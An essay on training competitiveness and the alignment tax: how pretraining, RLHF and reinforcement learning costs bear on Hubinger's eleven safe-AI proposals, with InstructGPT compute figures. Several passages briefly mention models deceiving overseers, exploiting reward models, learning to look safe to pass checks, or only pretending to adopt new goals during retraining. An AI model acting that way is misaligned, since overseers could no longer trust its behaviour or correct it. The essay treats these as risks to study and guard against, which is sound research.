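# Pretraining costs and the training competitiveness of alignment proposals

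## Pretraining, fine-tuning and the idea of training competitiveness

Training competitiveness is a test for proposals to build safe artificial intelligence. A proposal passes if a developer with some lead over its rivals could train a system that way and still be ahead at the end. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposed the test in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). If training safely costs ten times as much as training carelessly, careless developers will probably finish first, and the safe method will do little good however well it works.

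Whether an alignment method is expensive depends on what training has already been done. Nearly all of today's leading systems begin as a base model, a general-purpose model produced by a very large training run, and most methods for making a system safe start from that model.

### How developers make a model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training changes the parameters a little at a time so that the outputs improve by some measure. Developers do this in stages.

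The first stage, pretraining, starts with a network with random parameters and an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, often with code and images. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more likely. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model that can continue almost any text plausibly. It has picked up grammar, facts and programming because they all help with prediction. But it is awkward to use. Given a question, it may continue with five more questions, since the web is full of lists of questions.

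All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, for which developers collect prompts and write good answers to them (or have another model write them). The base model trains on these demonstrations with much the same next-token objective as in pretraining, but on far less data. The resulting model answers questions in the manner of the demonstrations.

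The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces outputs, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In RLHF, the scores are based on human judgements. The fine-tuned model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a person picks the best one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how much a person would like the answer. The main model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This saves a great deal of human labour, because the reward model can score millions of answers, far more than people have time to read. But it only approximates human judgement, and the main model can learn to exploit its mistakes. Jan Leike, who worked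 on these methods at OpenAI, lists the whole sequence in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. For systems of the ChatGPT period, developers collected prompts and then demonstrations, fine-tuned on the demonstrations, collected comparisons, trained reward models, ran the reinforcement learning and had people evaluate the result, usually with some debugging at each step.

The newest large stage is reinforcement learning on many problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics questions with known solutions or coding tasks with tests. The model makes many complete attempts at each problem, called rollouts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The result is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Because nobody has to judge the rollouts by hand, developers can run this stage at a very large scale. But each rollout may be thousands of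 tokens long, so generating them becomes a large part of the cost of training.

Developers count this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. About a third of that pays for the network's predictions; the rest pays for working out how to change each parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Writing text takes only the prediction part, around 2 × N per token.

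The cost of a training run depends on hardware utilization as well as the number of FLOP. Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical top speed that goes into useful arithmetic, and it is always below 100%. On 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the run above takes about 17 days at 40% utilization and almost 70 days at 10%, and the developer pays for the chips the whole time. Reinforcement learning tends towards the low end of this range. The model generates rollouts one token at a time, so its chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory, and chips that have finished short rollouts may sit idle until the long ones end. The same number of FLOP can therefore cost a good deal more in rollouts than in pretraining.

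### What Hubinger meant by competitive

Hubinger judged each proposal on two safety criteria and two competitiveness criteria. Outer alignment is whether the goal that training rewards is a good one, and inner alignment is whether the trained system ends up pursuing that goal. Training competitiveness is whether a team, or group of teams, with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure "without completely throwing away that lead". Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do what people want advanced AI for, such as filling economic roles. He wanted proposals to be both safe and competitive, because building nothing would be perfectly safe but wouldn't help.

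Training competitiveness has no fixed threshold, because it depends on how far ahead a team is. A team with a two-year lead can use a method that would make a team with a two-month lead lose it. Besides compute, human feedback, slow simulations and safety checks that a model keeps failing can all reduce a team's lead.

Microscope AI has a fair chance of being competitive on training, but not on performance for any use that needs an AI to act. Developers would train a network purely to predict some body of data, then use transparency tools (methods for reading what goes on inside a network) to find out what it has learned. People would act on that knowledge; the AI itself would not. Hubinger thought developers could probably train strong predictors competitively, given the success of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, though he left open how costly it would be to extract the knowledge. Microscope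 AI can't control a robot hand or take over the thousands of small decisions for which hiring a person would cost too much. But Hubinger thought it might be enough if people mostly want help with a few big decisions, such as those of a chief executive.

Reinforcement learning in rich, hard-to-simulate environments raises the opposite worry. It might produce a system that does everything people want, but the training could be far more expensive than language modelling because the agent has to generate its own experience and learns slowly from it. Hubinger notes that this expense is an objection only if a cheaper method would also produce a powerful system.

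### The alignment tax

The cost of safety is more commonly called the alignment tax. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which he credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The EA Forum's entry on the term lists an earlier page by Yudkowsky on a similar idea, *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, from February 2017.

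LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts financial cost, developer time, extra compute and lost performance, all relative to an unaligned alternative. At one extreme, the tax is zero and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the other, aligning the system destroys all of its usefulness. For cases in between, Christiano distinguishes getting developers to accept the tax from doing technical work to lower it.

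Leike divides the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to get from a pretrained model to one that is aligned enough to release.

He also measures the performance tax by how much more compute the aligned model needs at run time to match the unaligned one. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it has to write four answers on a tenth of all tasks, he puts the tax at 40%, but by the first calculation it should be 30%, because only three of the four answers are extra. The tax can also be negative. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, an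 early model trained with RLHF, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model.

The acceptable tax depends on how the AI system is used. Leike thought a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a model, because its customers can easily switch. He thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be tolerable for AI systems that do alignment research, since they aren't competing for customers.

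### Cost and date

Some weeks before Hubinger's survey, Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had proposed another division. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or operate, and date-competitive if it is ready as soon as they are, or not much later. Cost and date are separate because their relative importance depends on how AI develops. If the first system past some threshold improves itself very rapidly and gains a decisive advantage, a system twice as capable at half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, but price matters a lot. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* describes a dangerous period that could arise when safe systems are not date-competitive, in which people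 can build powerful unsafe systems but nobody yet knows how to build safe ones, even though the safe ones eventually cost about the same.

The three schemes line up fairly well.

| What one measures | Hubinger | Kokotajlo | Leike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expense of building the system | Training competitiveness | Cost | Development tax |
| Time until it is ready | Training competitiveness | Date | Time-to-deployment tax |
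| Quality of the finished system | Performance competitiveness | Performance | Performance tax |
| Expense of running it | No clear place | Cost | Performance tax, if counted in extra compute |

Hubinger pointed out most of this correspondence himself in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Three kinds of competitiveness*, where he said that training competitiveness was roughly Kokotajlo's cost and date competitiveness combined. Kokotajlo agreed, but said the match would fail if running a system became an important part of its cost. He expected running costs to matter much less than the costs of creating the system. That assumption was reasonable in 2020 but is less safe for reasoning models, which generate a lot of text both in training and in use.

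Leike's taxes and Hubinger's test also differ in scope, which matters more for comparing proposals. Leike's development and time-to-deployment taxes cover only alignment work, and time to deployment is counted from when the pretrained model already exists. Hubinger's test covers the entire training procedure. A method can therefore have a heavy development tax compared with other alignment methods and still be training competitive, because it adds little to the cost of the whole system.

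Christiano would rather combine performance and cost and treat only the date as a separate question. He said in the same discussion that one can usually trade performance for cost, so a single figure, the percentage of overhead at which a method is competitive, can cover both. Kokotajlo answered that the exchange rate varies too much. Doubling a system's intelligence might be worth a fourfold cut in price in an ordinary economy and a hundredfold cut in a strategic contest between great powers. I find Kokotajlo's answer persuasive for finished systems, and microscope AI supports it, since no amount of extra training will make microscope AI act. But a percentage is more useful for comparing the training costs of two methods that yield similar systems.

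Christiano also said he would expect the overhead to be small when building and running the reward function, which scores the model's behaviour, takes little compute compared with training the model itself. The more expensive the model is to train, the easier this condition is to meet. Pretraining has traditionally been the largest training expense, and careful and careless developers alike have to pay for it. Leike likewise supposed that on a level playing field, all the competing companies would have pretrained models of roughly equal ability. This raises the question of whether differences in training cost still matter if every method starts from the same expensive model.

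## What the 2020 survey said about the training cost of eleven proposals

In the 2020 survey, Hubinger briefly discussed the training competitiveness of each of the eleven proposals, but he gave no cost figures and did not rank them. Most of his judgments compare one proposal with another under some condition. For example, he thought approval would probably be a better training signal than imitation, unless an automatic measure of imitation turned out to be just as informative. He also warned that these were his own versions of the proposals, which their inventors might not endorse, and that he had ordered them to make them easiest to explain.

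The proposals share most of their parts. In *A space of proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), a response to the survey, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo uses a grouping from another researcher, Rohin Shah. Seven of the eleven proposals combine a recursive training method, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, with some way of checking the result. Two combine a non-recursive method with a check. The remaining two, microscope AI and STEM AI, avoid building a general-purpose agent.

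### The amplification step

Most of the recursive proposals rely on an operation that Hubinger writes as Amp(M), in which a person, H, answers a question with the help of a model, M. Suppose a school wants to know whether to buy or lease three buses, and M can so far answer only simple questions.

1. H receives the question: should the school buy or lease?
2. H breaks it into easier questions. What does a new bus cost? What does it cost to maintain one for ten years? What does a lease cost per year?
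3. M answers each of them.
4. H compares the figures and writes an answer, such as "buy, if the school will keep the buses for at least seven years".
5. Training adjusts M so that it gives something close to this answer when it sees only the original question.

The first four steps are Amp(M). The fifth is distillation, which trains a model to imitate the outputs of another model or, as here, of a person and a model working together. Imitative amplification repeats these five steps. After training on enough questions of this kind, M can answer the bus question by itself, and H can use it for something harder, such as the school's whole transport budget.

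Each round adds a layer of help. Suppose H always asks three subquestions and M learns to copy perfectly. In the first round, M learns to answer like one person working alone. In the second, it learns to answer like a person with three such helpers, or 4 people, in the third like 13 people, and by the fifth like 121. But producing one training answer still takes only one person and three calls to M, because M has learned to imitate the lower layers. The limit is an endless tree of people consulting people, which Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger notes that the method is training competitive only if M compresses what its targets do. If M had to run the whole tree for each answer, the computation needed would grow as fast as the tree.

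Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, roughly estimated how much extra computation the loop needs. They trained small neural networks on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a graph of 64 points and 128 links. Compared with ordinary training on the correct answers, amplification took modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because Amp(M) first has to produce the answers that M will learn from. The elapsed time was no longer, since a second machine generated those answers in parallel.

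The bigger saving was in expert effort. Amplification needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to break a question up and put the answers back together, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. It needed so few because the researchers trained a second model to predict H's decisions and used it in place of H. But H in these experiments was a hand-written program, not a person. Christiano and colleagues said their results did not show whether people can break up interesting real problems, and they expected realistic tasks to need far more examples. So the twofold overhead was measured only on toy problems, and nobody had measured the saving in human time.

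To save more of people's time, Hubinger suggests letting M play H's part for a fixed fraction of questions, or whenever M is confident. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) mentions training systems to do the two jobs left to H, finding good subquestions and combining the answers.

### Ways of checking the model

Imitating good answers doesn't guarantee that M has the goals its developers want, so every proposal also includes some inspection of the model. The simplest method is to inspect the model with transparency tools after training. If people find something wrong, they throw the model away and start again. Hubinger compares this to a mulligan in golf, a comparison he takes from Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks. Unlike a mulligan, which is a free second shot, a second training run costs money.

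Intermittent oversight moves the inspection earlier. Whenever developers update the model that M is learning to imitate, H and an earlier version of M together check the current M for deception or other catastrophic behaviour. Relaxed adversarial training makes the inspection part of the training objective, so M learns both to imitate Amp(M) and to lower the probability of catastrophe that Amp(M) assigns to it.

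Hubinger hopes that the overseer can check for myopia instead of detecting deception directly. A myopic model chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to what HCH would say, and not by its later consequences, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone for a future benefit. If myopia is easier to verify than honesty, the checks would take fewer resources, but nobody knew in 2020 how hard it would be to verify.

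### Four proposals without amplification

In reinforcement learning with transparency tools, developers train agents in an environment where honesty, cooperation and acceptance of human correction help them succeed, and then inspect the result. The aim is to imitate whatever made people cooperative as they evolved. Hubinger cites OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, in which agents learned by playing against each other, as existing work of this type. The proposal could be far more expensive than language modelling because an agent has to learn from attempts made by its current version, so developers can't collect the data once and reuse it as they can with text. Environments that teach good behaviour may also be harder to simulate. But Hubinger called the comparison "a moot point" if language modelling can't produce anything powerful.

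Microscope AI's prospects were better because its training is ordinary prediction, and the doubt is about the cost of extracting knowledge from the trained model. In a podcast interview soon afterwards, the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*, Hubinger cited GPT-3 as further evidence that developers already knew how to train powerful predictors.

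STEM AI is a model trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, with transparency tools to make sure that it reasons about nothing else. A system with very little knowledge of people should be worse at manipulating them. The restriction on training data also rules out starting from a base model pretrained on internet text. Hubinger's assessment of its training competitiveness depends on how hard such problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics. Researchers had made real progress on theorem proving and protein folding by 2020, but he thought it was unclear how well those techniques would scale to difficult problems.

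Narrow reward modelling comes from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind. Much as in RLHF, developers train a reward model on human feedback while training an agent to pursue the reward. Hubinger's version keeps the agent to one domain, trains it to stop when it meets a situation too unlike its training, and has a person inspect both networks. It is competitive if reward modelling proves to be a compute- and data-efficient way to teach tasks that are hard to define. Rival methods in 2020 included imitation and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Hubinger was quite uncertain which method would do best. He thought a major advantage of reward modelling was that people only have to give feedback on what the agent does, which can be easier to get and more reliable than demonstrations of the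 task. Developers can also use inverse reinforcement learning to build a first reward model and then refine it with feedback.

### Amplification and its variants

Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight has to meet two conditions to be competitive to train. First, imitation must give a rich enough signal for the model to learn from a reasonable number of examples. Hubinger expected this to hold for highly cognitive tasks such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control, so the method should be competitive if people mostly want advanced AI for cognitive work. Second, the model must be able to pass the overseer's inspections. If training naturally produces networks that the overseer can't understand, the model might never pass, however little training the imitation needs.

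He was hopeful but not confident about the first condition. In the Future of Life Institute interview he said that imitative amplification, the proposal he had worked on most, resembles the language modelling that had worked so well for GPT-2 and GPT-3. He also said that the human data is difficult to collect and that imitation might not teach long-term planning, and he concluded, "I think we really don't know what the training competitiveness is going to be".

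Using relaxed adversarial training instead of intermittent checks may raise training costs by requiring much more oversight in total. But it also trains the model to pass the overseer's checks, which lowers costs by making a pass more likely. This second effect has to be large for the switch to save money overall, and it might not be, because the model can learn to satisfy the overseer by making its workings harder to interpret.

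Approval-based amplification changes the fifth step of the bus example. M writes its own answer about the buses, H judges it with M's help, and training makes approved answers more likely. Relaxed adversarial training runs alongside. Hubinger thought this approach could well be more efficient than imitation, because recognising a good answer is usually easier than writing one, and a person's judgement may carry more information than an automatic measure of the distance between two answers. But he doubted that this was always so, because a strong language model could compute quite an informative distance. That distance would also be more convenient for training, because the algorithm can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect it, which it can't do with a person's opinion. A model rewarded for approval might also learn to hide how it wins that approval, which would make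 the safety check harder to pass.

In recursive reward modelling, H and M together give the feedback from which a reward model learns, and the next version of M learns to earn that reward. *AI Alignment* (2023) describes it as a sequence of agents. The first learns from human feedback alone, and each later agent learns a harder task from feedback that people give with the previous agent's help. To be training competitive, it needs reward modelling to be efficient for a single general model across a whole collection of poorly defined tasks, which is more than the narrow version needs. Like approval, it needs feedback but no demonstrations. Unlike approval, which is given one step at a time, it lets the model pursue reward over many steps, so on a long project the agent can learn that an early decision led to a good result much later. However, it may no longer be possible to check that the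 model is myopic at every step.

Two more proposals return to reinforcement learning. In the first, amplification with an auxiliary RL objective, M still imitates Amp(M) and has to satisfy the overseer, but it also receives a reward when H performs well in some environment with M's advice. For the bus question, H might run a simulated bus company for ten simulated years while M answers questions. Hubinger thought the added reward could make training significantly more competitive than imitation alone, although developers would have to pay to run the environment. It could also be more competitive than pure reinforcement learning, because M can learn from imitation on every answer, while a pure RL agent may go a long time without any reward.

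For safety, developers would probably want to reduce the weight of the environment's reward as training goes on, so that M ends up imitating HCH. The money spent on training in the environment then helps only if succeeding there is similar to imitating HCH well. He thought language modelling or winning human approval, perhaps in debates, might be suitable tasks.

The second is amplification alongside RL, in which developers train two models. One is an agent that learns in an environment with few restrictions apart from an overseer's penalty for dangerous behaviour. The other is a question-answering model, M, which learns to imitate Amp(M) and to give H the information H needs to predict the agent. After training, developers discard the agent and deploy only M. Hubinger thought this could be significantly more or significantly less competitive than other forms of amplification. It could be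 more competitive because an ordinary RL agent does the hard learning, or less because the two models must be trained together and explaining the agent may be hard for M. Getting M to predict the agent is more or less distillation, which was already fairly easy in 2020, but he added that the imitation objective complicates this.

### Debate and the price of a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge. Both see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the winner. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge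 doesn't need to know everything about holidays. Each debate follows a single line of argument, so it can stay short even when the number of possible arguments is vast.

Hubinger's version also lets the debaters question earlier versions of each other and look inside each other for signs of deception. He compared training by debate with the self-play that had produced programs for Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft, and thought it might be fairly competitive for the same reason. But a program can play millions of games of Go unsupervised because the rules determine the winner, whereas a person has to judge each debate. If a judge needs five minutes per debate, one person can judge about a hundred in a working day, and a million debates would take around ten thousand working days. So either the model has to learn from far fewer debates than a Go program has games, or something that needs less human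 time has to replace the judge.

The obvious replacement is a model that predicts the judge's decisions. Irving and colleagues had already suggested this, and argued that the predictor can be less capable than the debaters, and can learn from less data, if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. In their only experiment, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that saw six pixels in all. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the experiment didn't test whether a predictor saves human time, because the judge was already a program.

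Leike and colleagues' *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* asked whether truth has the advantage in debate when statements are not easy to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are much more persuasive than they are. These safety questions also affect training cost. If good judging is hard, a model that predicts it needs more data and capacity, which removes much of the saving. Hubinger thought a predictor could solve the data problem while creating new safety or competitiveness problems, and in the Future of Life Institute interview he said that getting data was probably the biggest problem for debate.

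### What drives the cost

The same few causes keep coming up in these verdicts. The table sorts the proposals by cause.

| Cost driver | Where it matters most | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Running environments | RL with transparency tools; amplification with an auxiliary RL objective; amplification alongside RL | Environments that are easier to simulate; imitating people who already act competently |
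| Richness of the training signal | Both forms of imitative amplification | Approval, a learned reward or an added RL objective |
| Human time | Debate; imitative amplification | Models that predict what the person would do or decide |
| Oversight bandwidth (how much inspection the overseer must do) | Every proposal with relaxed adversarial training | Inspecting only at intervals |
| Number of models trained | Amplification alongside RL; both forms of reward modelling | Using copies of one model in several roles |
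| Chance that a safety check ever passes | Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight; approval-based amplification | Training the model to pass; better transparency tools |

STEM AI and microscope AI hardly appear in the table because their main difficulties are specific to them. STEM AI has to solve scientific problems that are hard for machine learning, and microscope AI requires extracting knowledge from a network.

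Ngo's follow-up, *A space of proposals for building safe advanced AI*, ranks the proposals by human effort more clearly than the survey does. Imitative amplification requires the most from the supervisor, who has to come up with a good action at every step. In the approval-based approach, the supervisor only has to recognise good actions, and in standard reinforcement learning, only good outcomes. Multi-agent training, microscope AI and STEM AI don't require even that. But Ngo also lists multi-agent training and STEM AI as the proposals that depend most on the choice of environment or data. Developers who save money on human supervision may therefore have to spend it on building environments.

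The last row of the table could be the most expensive, because a failed check can multiply the entire training cost. If a finished model passes with probability p, and each failure means a new, independent run, the developer should expect to pay for 1/p runs. That is two runs if half of all models pass and ten if a tenth do. Relaxed adversarial training therefore lowers the expected cost only if it raises the chance of passing by a larger factor than it raises the cost of a run. Suppose it makes a run 50% more expensive but raises the chance of passing from 25% to 75%. The expected cost falls from four ordinary runs to two. If the chance rises only to 30%, the expected cost goes up to five. If the model passes because it has learned to look safe, the method has failed even if it lowers the cost.

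### Which proposals are cheaper than which

Eleven proposals make 55 pairs, and Hubinger directly compares well under half of them. These comparisons give at best a partial order, which leaves many pairs unranked.

The survey's firmest comparison is that language modelling is cheaper to train than full-scale reinforcement learning in complex environments. Imitative amplification should therefore be cheaper to train than RL with transparency tools, at least for tasks that language can express. Approval-based amplification probably learns more efficiently than imitative amplification. Recursive reward modelling has the same advantage over imitation in the type of human input it needs, and it may do better than approval on long tasks. An auxiliary RL objective improves the training signal of imitative amplification but adds the cost of an environment.

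The survey leaves open whether relaxed adversarial training is cheaper than intermittent oversight, and whether amplification alongside RL is cheaper than the other forms of amplification. Hubinger gives reasons on both sides of each question. He doesn't rank debate against amplification on training cost, but compares debate with game-playing programs, where its need for a human judge is a disadvantage. It is unclear where STEM AI would rank.

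One can't safely chain these comparisons together, because they measure different things. A rough formula for the training bill is

training cost ≈ (examples needed) × (cost per example) + (checks and repeated runs)

The comparison between approval and imitation is mainly about the number of examples, not the cost of each one. If approval needs a third as many examples but each costs four times as much, it is a third more expensive overall. The case against reinforcement learning is stronger because it covers both factors: the agent needs many attempts and has to generate each one afresh. But the survey gives no figures even for this case, and its ranking would be the same whether reinforcement learning cost twice as much as language modelling or a thousand times as much.

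### Early objections

Several readers questioned these comparisons when Hubinger posted the survey online. One doubted that evaluation gives a richer signal than imitation, because a score is a single number, or even just a yes or no, while a demonstration contains the full behaviour. This reader suggested that the real advantage of evaluation is that people can use it on many more problems. Hubinger replied that evaluation is richer in many cases, and told the reader to compare reinforcement learning with copying recorded behaviour.

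I think the survey uses "richer" in two senses. Imitation usually provides more information per example, because a 200-token answer gives a model 200 separate predictions to learn from, while an approval score gives it one number for the whole answer. But approval applies to answers the model itself writes, including its characteristic mistakes and any answers better than a person would have written. Which matters more depends on the stage of training. A model that can barely write a sentence will learn much faster from text than from disapproval, whereas a fluent model may have little left to learn from copying. The general claim that approval has an advantage in training cost is therefore weaker than it looks in the survey.

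Another reader thought that relying on human feedback ruled out most of the list, because a chess program that waited for a person's opinion of every move could never keep up with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned by playing itself. This is a good argument about chess, where the rules determine a perfect score, but it is weaker for the tasks that led people to propose amplification and debate. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of designing a transit system and making economic policy, for which no program can produce the right score. Even a careless developer would have to use human judgement, wait years for results or train on some cheap substitute for the right score. The proposals really have to compete with that substitute, which may cost much less. A reply to the objection added that an expensive solution would still be better than none.

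A third objection was to separating training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. The reader argued that if more training always yields a better system, a weak system just needs more training, and the only question is how quickly performance improves with spending. Someone else replied that performance eventually flattens out in most training setups, citing AlphaZero's playing strength. The reader accepted this for a single model but not for a family of models, since GPT-3 had presumably cost more to train than GPT-2 and was better for it. The reader seems right about scaling, but a larger budget wouldn't remove some limits, such as microscope AI's inability to act.

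### If reinforcement learning is necessary

The whole ordering depends mainly on whether language modelling, or something close to it, is enough to build a powerful system, a condition Hubinger attached to his first proposal. He thought this depended on whether developers must explicitly train models to act as agents, which he called a very open question. He noted that even if advanced AI has to be an agent, a model might become one by imitating people, who are already agents. In that case imitation would keep its cost advantage.

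If imitation isn't enough, careless developers need reinforcement learning too, so most of its cost falls on everyone and doesn't change a leading team's position. A safe proposal is then at a disadvantage only because of what it adds to the reinforcement learning its rivals would do anyway, such as an environment that is harder to simulate because it has to reward honesty, or a person who has to judge the outcome. A leading team can therefore use a method that is very expensive compared with language modelling and still keep most of its lead.

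## How a shared base model changes relative costs

The 2020 survey compares the proposals as complete training procedures. But if two procedures begin with the same pretraining, that pretraining may account for most of the cost of each.

Let P be the base cost, which is the cost of the pretraining that the methods share. Let a₁ and a₂ be the method costs, or what each method adds on top. The totals are P + a₁ and P + a₂, so the second method is more expensive overall by a factor of

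(P + a₂) / (P + a₁) = 1 + (a₂ − a₁) / (P + a₁)

If pretraining costs 100 and the two methods cost 2 and 6, the second method costs three times as much as the first, but the totals, 102 and 106, differ by only about 4%. If pretraining cost 1,000, the totals would differ by about 0.4%. As the pretraining cost grows, the ratio of the totals approaches 1.

This works only if method costs grow more slowly than the base cost. If a developer who spends ten times as much on pretraining also spends ten times as much on alignment, the totals become 1,020 and 1,060, and the difference is still 4%. Method costs also have to be small compared with the base cost. With the original base cost of 100, a developer who can accept a total 10% above the cheapest could pay up to 12.2 for the second method, about six times the cost of the first. A method that cost 100 would nearly double the total, even with a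 shared base.

### From the 2019 dilemma to implementation competitiveness

Kokotajlo described the choice between sharing a base model and training from scratch in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, published in December 2019, some months before the survey. "Prosaic" alignment means attempts to align AI built with roughly today's methods. He conjectured that the most capable AI would come from the best algorithms, trained on the best objectives and the best data, and that a developer who left out any of these would fall well behind. A developer who wanted to use debate could then either train a system to debate from scratch, which would probably make it much weaker than its rivals, or train the most capable system possible by the usual means and then retrain it to debate.

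Only the second plan has a shared base model. Kokotajlo objected to it because of safety, not cost. He feared that the first stage would produce a system with its own goals, and that this system might only pretend to adopt new ones during retraining.

In the comments, Hubinger replied that amplification and debate do assume that language modelling alone is enough to be competitive, and that this assumption is probably right. He argued that language contains enough structure to teach high-level thinking, and that this should be enough if the main job of the first very advanced system is to help build the second.

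Christiano was sceptical that predicting natural text or human demonstrations would suffice, but he also doubted that amplification and debate depended on this. If developers can train a language model further on "whatever other objectives we need", he said, they can do the same to some other kind of model. On this view, developers add an alignment method to whichever model is the most capable, so every method can share that model's main training cost.

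He preferred to train an agent and a question-answering model together, much as in amplification alongside RL, rather than fine-tuning at the end. This would give the question-answerer access to the agent's knowledge throughout training. He expected a question-answerer added afterwards to be less capable than the agent, because it couldn't use patterns learned from the main objective, and therefore to evaluate the agent's behaviour poorly.

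Kokotajlo asked whether this would be competitive, using the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. Would it have been nearly as good if it had learned to answer questions at the same time? Christiano divided this into two questions. The first was whether a network that can both play and answer questions has to be much larger than one that only plays. He thought it reasonably likely that it doesn't, since it only has to answer questions about things it already knows. The second was whether training can find such a network in only slightly more time, and he thought it probably can. In the notation above, he expected a to be small compared with P, though no one in the discussion had measurements.

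The joint-training comment is certainly Christiano's, because Hubinger quoted it under his name two months later in *Synthesizing amplification and debate*. The authorship of the other comments is inferred from their content and from Kokotajlo's edit to his post, which mentions what "Evan and Paul" had said. In the same edit, Kokotajlo conceded that the dilemma disappears if the most capable AI is not an agent. He apparently also wrote a later comment saying that pretrained language models have mostly turned out not to be agents, and that he should have doubted this less.

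By 2023, developers had made large language models this way, and the argument from a shared base had become more explicit. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) proposed treating a pretrained model as a predictor of the world and steering it, through prompts or fine-tuning, to predict something useful, such as what a human researcher would write after a year on a problem. They renamed training competitiveness "implementation competitiveness". A proposal fails this test if it is significantly harder to carry out than the alternatives, for instance because it requires more compute or data. Unlike the 2020 definition, which concerns whether a team keeps its lead, this one compares a method directly with its competitors.

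*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that its approach would hopefully be competitive by default. The vast majority of the compute for large language models went into pretraining, and the paper's guess is that fine-tuning mostly directs abilities the model already has. If fine-tuning simply selects which part of the world the model predicts, the approach is a variation on what leading developers already do. The paper expects some overhead, because building a model that never predicts the output of other AI systems takes more care than building one that sometimes does.

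They acknowledged that their argument fails if the fine-tuning they need is substantially harder than the usual kind. They also said that if the usual kind turns the model into something other than a predictor, developers who adopt the approach would have to drop or greatly change that fine-tuning. And if a new paradigm replaces pretraining followed by fine-tuning, they wrote, "all bets are off".

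Hubinger and colleagues applied the same reasoning to transparency tools. They said that needing these tools doesn't make their approach less competitive than other safe ones, because any safe approach that uses large language models may need them too. This is correct when comparing safe approaches, but a careless developer can skip the tools, so the cost of the tools still matters when competing with that developer.

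### What it cost to train InstructGPT

The best historical figures come from InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports the training compute for the largest version, which started from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

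| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

The first figure agrees with the rule of thumb for pretraining. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3,650 petaflop/s-days.

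Reinforcement learning took twelve times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, but adding it after fine-tuning would have raised a developer's total compute by only 1.6%, from about 3,645 petaflop/s-days to about 3,705. The formula predicts this effect, which is stronger here than in the example with 2 and 6.

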